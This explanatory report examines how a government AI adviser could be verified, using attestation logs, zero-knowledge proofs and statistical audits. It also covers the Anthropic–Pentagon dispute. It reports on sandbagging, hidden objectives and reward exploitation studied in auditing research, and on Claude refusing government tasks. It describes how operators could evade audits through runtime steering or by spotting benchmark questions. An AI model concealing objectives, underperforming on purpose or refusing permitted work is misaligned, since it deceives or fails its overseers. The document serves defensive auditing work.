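A manifest protects people only if they all see the same one. A custodian under pressure could show the legislature one list of approved hashes and send a different one to the head of government's terminal. A public log makes this difficult because anyone can read it and its operator can only add to it. The entries form a tree of hashes, so any change to an old entry alters the value at the top.

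Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, describes such a log for the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple logs the measurement of every production release, and a phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement matches an entry. To run a special version for one person, Apple would first have to list that version publicly, or that person's phone would send nothing. Confer, a much smaller chatbot service run by Signal's Moxie Marlinspike, applies the same rule. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) describes Confer as a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read.

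The company that approves the software need not own the machines that run it. In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Intel and NVIDIA chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. A custodian could likewise rent computing power without giving the machines' owner a say in the adviser's instructions.

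Some services work without a log. jer and extro compile the accepted measurements into their open-source app, so they cannot change what one user's copy accepts without visibly releasing a new version to everyone. This protection depends on having many users, so it may not work for a head of government, whose terminal might run the only copy of its app.

Apple's design also benefits from having many users. It hides who is asking, which makes it hard to steer a chosen person's requests to a compromised server. When an adviser has only one principal, there are no other users to hide her among and none who might notice an odd entry in the log, so someone would need to be assigned to read it. Alternatively, many offices could share one configuration. A change made for one office would then affect them all, and more people would have reason to object.

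Shiina and colleagues describe two ways an operator can still mislead people who read its log. It can show different histories to different readers (a "split view") or replay an old but valid history (a rollback). Detecting either requires someone besides the operator, such as independent witnesses or readers who compare what they see. In Xie and colleagues' design, each client stores the last top value it saw and requires proof that the current log extends it.

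Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind a logged measurement, but inspectors of an adviser would need to read a new prompt before it took effect. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes auditors who compare hardware certificates with published fingerprints and keep copies over time, so that they can later establish what ran on a given day. A committee investigating last year's strike would need those copies.

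### Passing an approved change through the log

A log can contain doctored prompts as well as approved ones, so the client needs a rule for which entries to trust. The release procedure of Xie and colleagues provides most of that rule. The operator builds the software, signs a manifest naming the source, the build recipe and the resulting measurement, and adds the manifest to the log. The client accepts the measurement only if the signature is valid, a review finds the source acceptable, the log contains the entry, the log extends the version seen before, and a fresh build from the same source gives the same measurement. For the adviser, the sequence might run like this.

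1. The aides send the custodian the wording they want and their reason for it.
2. The custodian logs the request, tests how the adviser behaves with the new wording, and accepts or refuses it.
3. If it accepts, it builds the new configuration and signs a numbered manifest with the new hashes.
4. The log adds the manifest and returns proof that it has done so.
5. Inspectors with security clearance rebuild the configuration and confirm the measurement.
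6. The head of government's terminal checks the signature, the log entry and the log's continuity, accepts the new measurement and stops accepting the old one.
7. The server restarts with the new configuration, and its next attestation has to match.

The terminal has to stop accepting the old measurement because old entries stay in the log permanently. A client that accepted any logged version would not have required a new decision when xAI returned to an earlier Grok prompt.

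The procedure could take days, but many proper corrections don't need it. If the adviser's map is out of date, or an ally has privately promised support, the aides can attach the new map or a note of the promise to their question. The measurement stays the same, and $H_I$ covers the attachment. Only changes to standing instructions, such as "leave out speculative risks", have to go through the log. This division isn't perfect, because an attached document can also contain instructions.

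Publishing the hash of a classified prompt carries a small risk, because someone who has the old prompt could guess the added sentence, hash the result and check it against the log. Mixing a secret random number into the hash prevents this. The timing of entries would still be public, though, and a foreign intelligence service might draw conclusions from a new version logged two days before an operation.

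### What a valid record leaves open

Attestation shows which code ran, not whether its advice is good, so a poorly trained model can produce what Bicakci calls "attestable but poor evaluations". Reviewing the code helps only with the parts that people can read. The trusted part of Xie and colleagues' relay is 851 lines long, and when they planted ten violations of its security rules, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten. Nobody can inspect a model's 32 billion weights this way, so a custodian also has to test the adviser's behaviour.

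The principal's office can also withhold facts. The two file hashes would let an applicant prove that the office had trimmed her proposal, but they can't reveal a document that nobody submitted. If the aides leave out the pessimistic damage assessment, the record will still correctly show that the approved adviser read everything it received. The agencies that write such assessments could send them directly to the custodian, which would log a hash of each on arrival. A reviewer could then compare the documents the custodian received with those the adviser read. This check would still miss facts known only to the head of government and her aides.

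The aides can also move their sentence, "Treat the policy as settled and advise on execution", from the system prompt into the question, which leaves the measurement unchanged. $H_I$ does change, but a hash can only confirm a saved copy of the text, so the custodian would have to store the conversations as well as the hashes. Where staff pass on a leader's questions, *AEX* would be a useful addition because each trusted intermediary that rewrites a request signs a receipt linking the question she typed to the one the model received. If she argues with the adviser herself until it gives the answer she wants, the stored conversation will show that too, but the design would not prevent it.

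Repeated questions are harder to trace. Aides can ask the same question twenty times and keep only the one favorable answer, which will have a valid record. Bicakci's log would show if the other nineteen records had been deleted, but not if they had never been written.

Shiina and colleagues' CORDE system has a mechanism for protecting users' private data that could also close this gap. Before anything derived from a user's data goes to the provider or an outside service, the software must log its exact contents, its recipient and the reason, then wait for confirmation. The entries are numbered consecutively and the log signs the latest number, so a missing entry is obvious. A custodian could apply the same rule to advice and release no answer until the log had numbered it. A reviewer who found the printed endorsement at number 20 would then ask for the other nineteen. The delay would probably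 be slight, since CORDE lengthened the average task from 153.7 to 154.3 seconds over 723 test tasks with frequent calls to outside services.

A TEE doesn't guarantee that a service stays up, either. Aides who can cut the power can shut the adviser down, but they can't change what it says, and the head of government would at least notice the outage.

The design still depends on the chip maker. Bicakci warns that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor's design might be able to forge reports, and suggests using several vendors' chips for high-stakes decisions. In Google's data centres, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, a certificate company, is providing independent attestation there in addition to Google's own. Someone with physical possession of the machine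 may also be able to defeat attestation, so it matters who holds it.

A provider's claim to use TEEs is weak evidence by itself. Miller describes a campaign that planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only TEE-based inference. Three cases are too few to support a conclusion about TEEs in general, but they are a good reason to check the evidence behind a provider's claim.

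### Proofs that need no trusted chip

*FlashProve-Next* replaces the hardware's signature with a mathematical proof. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompt and sampling rule. After each response, it proves that it holds a computation that is consistent with the commitment and leads to that response. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights or the prompt. The aides' extra sentence would conflict with the commitment, just as it would change a measurement.

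Proving every step would take too long, so the system checks randomly chosen blocks of the computation. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is bad, $k$ random samples all miss it with probability

$$(1-\sigma)^k.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=105$, this is $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that made $2^{64}$ attempts would have at most a $2^{-41}$ chance of getting one past these samples. Catching fraud that affects only a tenth of the work takes 691 samples instead of 105, and the proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

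At the default setting, just under half of the computation, or just under half of the generated tokens (words or pieces of words), could be wrong without the proof failing. That is reasonable against a company that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, because the substitution makes nearly all of the computation wrong. It suits advice poorly, because deleting one "not" can reverse a recommendation, and the paper lists small changes to the output among the things its method does not protect against. An attested record would catch that deletion, because the output would no longer match $H_O$.

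Speed is the other obstacle. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of graphics-processor time to produce and about 10 milliseconds to check. Bicakci considers such proofs too computationally demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, which is only a rough guess, a 60-billion-parameter adviser would need about 12.5 hours of processor time per answer. A government could wait that long before a war, though perhaps not for routine questions, and could shorten the wait by spreading the work over many processors. The fast version still lacks a complete argument that its proofs reveal nothing about the hidden prompt, so a custodian with classified instructions would have reason to hold off on using it.

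## Audits of AI services: testing whether a system answers like its reference model

An attested record proves which configuration produced an answer, but only if the operator runs the adviser in a TEE and hands over the evidence. A divergence audit needs only answers from the operator. Many customers use language models through an API, which lets their programs send questions to a model on someone else's servers. Researchers developed the audit's statistical tests because the seller can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one it bills for. With a government adviser, the worry is that the substitute is more agreeable, and some tests that detect a cheaper model are bad at detecting an agreeable one.

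### The hypothesis under test

Write $P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the reference model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $P_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)$ for the same probability at the deployed adviser. These are probabilities because a language model picks its words partly by chance, so even an untouched adviser will word its objection to a strike differently each time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, state the null hypothesis, the claim that the auditor tries to refute, in essentially this form:

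$$H_0:\quad P_{\text{dep}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every question } x \text{ that users might ask.}$$

The auditor collects answers from both systems and rejects $H_0$ if they differ by more than chance would explain. The test's significance level, usually 5%, is the share of honest operators it wrongly flags, and its power is the share of dishonest ones it catches. Failing to reject $H_0$ does not prove it, because the auditor may have asked too few questions or the wrong ones.

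An operator can also cheat only some of the time. If it sends a share $q$ of the questions to an altered model, the auditor faces a mixture,

$$P_{\text{dep}}=(1-q)\,P_{\text{ref}}+q\,P_{\text{alt}},$$

which gets harder to tell from the reference model as $q$ shrinks.

Cai and colleagues tried obvious ways to detect a mild substitution, in which a model is replaced by a quantised copy that stores its weights at lower precision to save memory. Text classifiers told the copy from the original with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing, although the same kind of classifier had separated entirely different models with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model what it was revealed its family at best, and a one-line system prompt telling it to call itself LLaMA made even that unreliable. Comparing answers word for word also failed, since even with the randomness switched off, commercial hosts and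 a local copy of the same model never matched exactly over 100 questions, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

The best statistical test then available measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are within each system with how similar they are between the two. The test could detect quantised copies of some large models. But when the copy answered only a fifth of the questions, the test's power fell to about 5%, so it flagged a cheating operator no more often than an honest one.

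Cai and colleagues got stronger evidence from log-probabilities, the probabilities that a model assigned to the words it chose, than from text alone. Commercial hosts often withhold log-probabilities, but a government could require its custodian to give them to the auditor.

### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed a test that needs only one answer per question from the system being audited. If the deployed adviser is the reference model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference model's own answers, and should be equally likely to rank anywhere among them.

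1. The auditor sends $n$ ordinary questions to the deployed adviser, once each. Zhu and colleagues used 100.
2. The reference model answers each question $m$ times, also 100 in their experiments.
3. The auditor scores every answer by how unexpected its wording is. At each position the reference model ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score $s$ is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the answer used.
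4. For question $i$, the auditor finds where the deployed adviser's score $s_i$ falls among the reference scores $s_{ij}$, and breaks ties with a random number $U_i$ between 0 and 1:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j: s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big).$$

5. Under $H_0$ the $n$ values of $r_i$ should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th smallest, $r_{(i)}$, with $g_i=(i-\tfrac12)/n$, the place where perfect spacing would put it. The Cramér–von Mises statistic adds up the squared gaps, plus a small constant:

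$$\omega^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)}-g_i\big)^2+\frac{1}{12n}.$$

An answer that scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, with no ties, gets $r_i=0.37$. If the $r_i$ values cluster near 1, the deployed adviser repeatedly uses words to which the reference model assigns low probability. With 100 questions, $\omega^2$ exceeds about 0.46 in 5% of audits when the adviser matches the reference model, so the auditor rejects $H_0$ above that value.

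Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every share of substituted answers from none to all. A test that caught every substitution above a 10% share and none below it would score 0.9, and one that never did better than its 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05. Their test scored 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden system prompts telling a model to ignore its safety rules, 0.39 to 0.64 against copies quantised to 4-bit weights, and only 0.05 to 0.13 against 8-bit copies. Missing the 8-bit copies matters little, because they behave almost like the original. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, an 8-bit copy of a 70-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on a broad test of knowledge, against 78.2% for the full version.

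The figures for hidden prompts may overstate how easily an audit would catch the aides, because the prompts tested were crude and probably changed the tone of nearly every answer. An instruction such as "Leave out speculative risks" might change only one answer in five. The experiments also cut every answer off at 30 tokens, roughly two dozen words, but an adviser may not raise its objection until the third paragraph.

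Zhu and colleagues list two further limits. They did not test against an operator who knows the method and reroutes the questions most likely to expose it. The auditor also needs a working copy of the genuine model, which rules out most commercial models. The second limit does not apply when a custodian keeps a reference model for this purpose.

### Honest differences in settings

When Zhu and colleagues audited real hosts, their test flagged one small Llama model at two companies in 96% and 99% of trials, but flagged the same model on a different graphics chip in only 9%. Either company might have substituted something, or might have been running the right model with different software. The MMD test compared answers character by character, so it flagged a third host in every trial because that host had dropped the space at the start of each answer. The rate fell to 21% once Zhu and colleagues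 put the space back.

Honest hosts choose different sampling temperatures (how much chance enters the choice of words), penalise repetition to different degrees and add their own default prompts. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the broader null hypothesis that some configuration in a set $\mathcal{C}$ of legitimate ones produced the answers. An honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers a little in the same direction, whereas occasionally substituting another model adds a few answers that look odd individually. The test removes the common shift and counts the odd answers.

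It begins by scoring each answer. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it. If $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$, and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance that the model itself would expect there at temperature $T$, the answer's score is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

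The model's own answers should score around zero, mostly between −2 and 2. The auditor next finds the single temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero, which accounts for the common shift, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a threshold for this count, the auditor uses simulated honest audits under every configuration in $\mathcal{C}$ and finds, for each configuration, the count that 95% of the audits do not exceed. The threshold is the highest of these counts. For 200 questions, it was between 5 and 8 answers.

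API-TAIL's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% across 26 honest services hosting two open models. When a cheaper model answered 10% of 200 questions, API-TAIL detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions, for less than 16 cents in API charges. Mei and colleagues also adapted the rank test and the MMD test to the same set of honest configurations, and neither detected any of the 10% substitutions they tried. Mei and colleagues developed API-TAIL, so their comparison may favor it, but a plausible explanation for the result is that a threshold high enough to accept every honest configuration also accepts many substitutions.

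The worst failure occurred when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. On long answers from the developer's own platform, API-TAIL caught this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the substitute supplied a quarter of the answers. Someone who wanted to bias an adviser would probably use a lightly retrained copy of the approved model, which could resemble that model even more closely than its previous release does.

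One host openly adds its own system prompt to every request, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. This host is a more realistic test of prompt detection than the jailbreaks. An auditor of a government adviser could detect changes more reliably, because the custodian has published the one configuration that should be running. The set $\mathcal{C}$ would shrink to that configuration on slightly different hardware, so the threshold could only fall or stay the same. The auditor would in any case have to remove the default system prompt that Mei and colleagues include among the legitimate variations, since the aides might add a prompt of their own.

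### What an audit of unofficial services found

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) applied tests of this kind to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models, often in countries where the makers do not offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. They then examined three in depth, each claiming to offer the same eight models, for a total of 24 combinations of service and model.

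The audit's main tool was a fingerprint test, which sends a fixed set of questions and matches the style of the replies to a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the replies matched a model other than the one advertised, and in three more the match was right but unusually loose. At two services, what customers bought as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a trial with known models, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, while the MMD test missed 19%. A 3% false-flag rate would produce fewer than one false flag among 24 cases on average, so it can't account for 11.

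Zhang and colleagues also gave the services exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on questions from the US medical licensing exam through the official API but about 37% through all three shadow services, even though its fingerprint matched at each. Its score on a test of legal reasoning also fell by more than 40 points. The researchers suspect that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. Conversely, the supposed GPT-5 with the fingerprint of a small model lost only 2 to 8 points on a mathematics competition.

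Running the correct model therefore did not guarantee correct answers. An adviser with the right weights but too little time to reason could easily overlook the risk of retaliation, so a custodian's published configuration should fix the reasoning budget as well as the prompt.

A service can also pass an audit and change its model the next day. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing small checks into ordinary use, daily or every few thousand requests. A quarterly audit would very likely have missed the prompt Grok used for four days in July 2025.

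### Counting objections

The rank test and API-TAIL both detect wording that the reference model would be unlikely to produce, but advice can be tilted without such wording. Suppose the reference model objects to a certain kind of plan in 60% of its answers and endorses it in the other 40%, and the aides lower the deployed adviser's objection rate to 40%. $H_0$ is then false, but both tests could have very little power to reject it. The reference model might easily have written the extra endorsements, so API-TAIL may count none of them. The rank test would detect the change only if endorsements used more or less predictable language than objections.

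The auditor can instead count the objections, as the New York Times in effect counted Grok's answers to political questions. The standard formula for comparing two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives the number of answers needed from each system:

$$n=\frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$. With $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.4$, the formula gives 97 answers from each system.

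An auditor can collect 97 answers from each system in an afternoon, which is enough to detect a fall in the rate of objections from 60% in the reference model to 40% in the deployed adviser. Smaller falls take many more answers. A fall to 50% takes 388 from each system, and a fall to 55% takes about 1,530. Answers from the reference model are easy to collect, and if the auditor collects thousands of them, so that the 60% is known almost exactly, about 48 answers from the deployed adviser are enough to detect the fall to 40%. A person or program also has to decide which answers count as objections. If one in ten is misclassified in each direction, the measured rates become 58% and 42%, and the number of answers needed from each system rises from 97 to 153.

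These figures assume that the auditor asks about the right subject. Suppose someone has steered the adviser on only 1% of topics. The chance that $n$ random questions all miss those topics is $0.99^n$, so the auditor needs 299 questions for a 95% chance of asking about at least one of them. A single endorsement on a steered topic would not show steering, because an unsteered adviser also endorses some plans. Collecting 97 answers on the steered topics would take about 9,700 random questions. The overall objection rate would fall only from 60% to 59.8%, and detecting that difference would take roughly 940,000 answers from each system.

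The auditor therefore has to choose consequential subjects in advance, such as the use of force, emergency powers, elections and investigations of the leader. If the auditor tests 20 subjects separately at the 5% significance level, an adviser that matches its reference model has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The usual correction is to test each subject at the 0.25% level. This raises the requirement to 186 answers per subject from each system, or 3,720 in total from the deployed adviser, which a custodian could collect every month.

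The operator must not be able to recognise the auditor's questions. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could evade an audit by spotting questions from a known benchmark and sending only those to the genuine model. The best disguise is to use the head of government's real consultations, which already contain her own phrasing and known views. The auditor can put each one, with its accompanying documents, to the reference model 100 times. As in the rank test, one answer from the deployed adviser to each question is enough.

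Replaying real questions also exposes aides who repeat a question until they get the answer they want. Suppose the reference model endorses each of three planned strikes in one run out of ten, and the advice that reached the head of government endorsed all three. If the aides had asked about each strike only once, they would get three endorsements one time in a thousand. Even if every endorsement had a valid attested record, the auditor would have good reason to ask how many times the aides had asked each question.

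### Weights or runtime steering

When an audit finds a difference, the answers alone cannot show who caused it, as Camargo (2026) proves in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*. For a given question, let $P(w)$ be the probability that a model's weights give to the next word $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other set of probabilities that uses only words possible under $P$. By Camargo's proposition, someone can turn $P$ into $Q$ while the model runs, without changing the weights.

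The proof takes a few lines. A language model computes a number $z(w)$ for each word, called a logit, and makes the word's probability proportional to $e^{z(w)}$. Suppose the operator adds a correction to each logit before the model chooses:

$$z'(w)=z(w)+\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}.$$

The new probability of $w$ is then proportional to

$$P(w)\cdot\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}=Q(w),$$

and since the values of $Q$ already add up to one, the new probabilities are exactly $Q$. Now take a second model whose weights produce $Q$ directly and which nobody steers. The two systems give every answer with the same probability, so no number of answers can tell them apart.

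Suppose a reference model, asked for a one-word verdict on a strike, answers "oppose" with probability 0.6 and "support" with probability 0.4. Adding 0.405 to the logit for "support" and subtracting 0.405 from the logit for "oppose" multiplies their probabilities by 3/2 and 2/3 respectively, so the two probabilities swap. A developer could have produced the same reversal through retraining, and the two methods would look identical from outside. Camargo extends the point informally to hidden prompts, retrieved documents and sampling settings, which can also produce overlapping behaviour.

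The proposition shows that a suitable correction exists but doesn't show that it is easy to find. For long answers, the operator would need to know $Q$ at every word, which might mean running a second model alongside the first. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its answers this way, and notes that open weights, log-probabilities or access to the code can narrow down the cause. The cause matters in practice because it affects whom the custodian should investigate. If the weights are responsible, the custodian needs to question the developer. Steering would put the custodian's own engineers or hosting company under suspicion, and a changed document store would point to the aides.

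### Combining the audit with attestation

Attestation can do much to help find the cause of a difference that an audit detects. If the measurement still matches the published configuration, the weights, prompt and other measured settings are probably not the cause, and the investigator should check what the measurement doesn't cover: the documents, the wording of the questions, or the path from the server to the screen. For this to work, the measurement has to cover more than the weights, and Camargo proposes signing hashes of the steering rules, sampling settings and serving code as well.

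| Problem | Attestation of the server | Audit of answers at the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Aides add a sentence to the system prompt | Detects it even if no answer changes | Detects it if enough answers change |
| Someone steers the adviser on one rare subject | Detects it if the steering rules are part of the measurement | Detects it only with enough questions on that subject |
| A program trims objections on the way to the screen | Misses it unless the screen checks a signed hash of the answer | Can detect it |
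| Aides repeat a question and print one answer | Misses it | Can detect it over several decisions |
| The operator refuses to provide evidence | Produces no result | Still works |
| The approved adviser itself has a hidden objective | Misses it | Misses it |

A hash comparison detects any change to the configuration but cannot show whether the change matters, so a corrected spelling mistake and an added instruction to support the war both produce a mismatch. An audit measures how far the advice has moved, so the spelling correction doesn't affect the result, but an audit can raise false alarms and miss changes.

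*AEX*, an intermediate design, has a second kind of receipt for programs that alter an answer on its way to the user. An approved redaction program would sign for its change, and an unapproved one that trimmed objections would break the chain of signatures. Another intermediate design, *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), has an auditor prepare a secret statistical watermark for each model before deployment and later look for it in the summaries of reasoning that accompany answers. The auditor needs no access to the running system, but the watermark verifies only the summary, so someone could still replace the answer.

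The slowdown from a TEE is not a strong reason to choose an audit alone. In tests by Cai and colleagues, a TEE reduced the output rate of a model with 8 billion parameters by 15% for a single request and by 3% when 64 requests arrived together. They see persuading providers to adopt TEEs as the main obstacle, and a custodian could remove it by making attestation a condition of the contract.

### When both copies share the flaw

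Suppose the approved model came out of training with a concealed preference for military action, whether by accident, through poisoned data or because a developer intended it. Both copies would have it, so $H_0$ would be true and the audit would correctly pass 95% of the time, however many questions the auditor asked. Someone therefore has to search the reference model for hidden preferences before anyone relies on it.

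Researchers have tested how well such searches work by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective.

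Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder game later that year. A team searched five models for ones that deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and did badly. An adviser that sees a fatal problem with a plan and does not mention it would be doing something similar to those models. The team had more access in the second phase than in the first.

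In the first phase, the team could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal signals, but could not train the models. After 160 hours, it had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three honest models as underperforming, partly because their makers had given them odd but harmless habits. In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example restored every underperformer's full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement alone did not prove that a model had been underperforming. The scores are only a rough guide because they come from one team testing five models.

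A custodian that holds the adviser's weights could allow this deeper access, which an ordinary API customer doesn't have. But the remedy that worked in Taylor and colleagues' game depended on having a correct answer to train on, which exists for a mathematics test but not for a decision about whether to launch a strike.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to disclose it. Several of these behaviours would be alarming in a government adviser, including deferring to users who are wrong, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, the AI company, while treating everyone else normally.

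The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could make ten guesses about each model. With conversation alone, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of attempts. The most effective tool, which used a helper model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue as raw text, raised this to 58%. Tools that look inside a model did worse on average, and one meant to push the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22%, largely because models then reported faults they didn't have.

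Different tools worked for different behaviours. Conversation rarely exposed the models that flattered only Anthropic researchers. When the investigator had these models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models that were easier to audit. The same method might reveal an adviser trained to please a particular leader. For models that deferred to mistaken users, summaries of long simulated conversations raised the investigator's score from 17 to 41 out of 64.

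These models acquired their behaviours through narrow, deliberate training, which may make them easier to catch than a model whose bias developed gradually. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also far from the strongest investigator available, so a custodian could expect to do better. Still, the tools averaged a 22% success rate on the models most thoroughly trained to hide their behaviour, and none beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Suppose a custodian thought there was a 10% chance that its adviser had a hidden objective, and ran a search that succeeds 22% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search found nothing, the chance would fall only to 8%.

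## Claude at the Pentagon, 2025–2026: a customer that replaced a supplier over its limits

A principal can switch to a rival system even if her current adviser passes every audit. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, shows how one powerful customer treated an AI system whose terms it could not set. The dispute was over what the military could use Claude for, not over unwelcome advice from Claude, so it is only indirect evidence of how a head of government would treat an adviser that objects to her plans.

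### From a $200 million agreement to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic eventually allowed military users to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack a target without a human decision.

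In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its limits and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the limits but kept the bans on those two uses. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

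The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In the same announcement he required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

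The designation rested on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts (Anthropic 2026, appeal brief), and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, passed in 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage an IT product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
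| First order | Suspended the measures on 26 March | Refused to suspend the exclusion on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Because the two early orders were split, Anthropic could not take part in new Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reported. The final rulings appear to leave the company in much the same position.

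Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government would probably appeal Lin's judgment. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

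### The argument from operational reliability

The government's most persuasive argument was that a commander needs to know before an operation that every tool will work in it. A commander cannot be sure of this if a supplier reserves a say over lawful missions, even if the supplier bears the military no ill will. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful uses of a system that missions depend on. Thayer was the only outside party to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit.

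Michael described two incidents in support. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, the worry is reasonable, because an operation might have to wait for the company's answer. The second incident is weaker support. An Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Lin's order notes that Michael identified nothing the company did to stop that use, and that before the ban Amodei told the department he had no objection to the use.

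The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave such incidents more weight. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He added that the dispute over the operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin's order describes one of the refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

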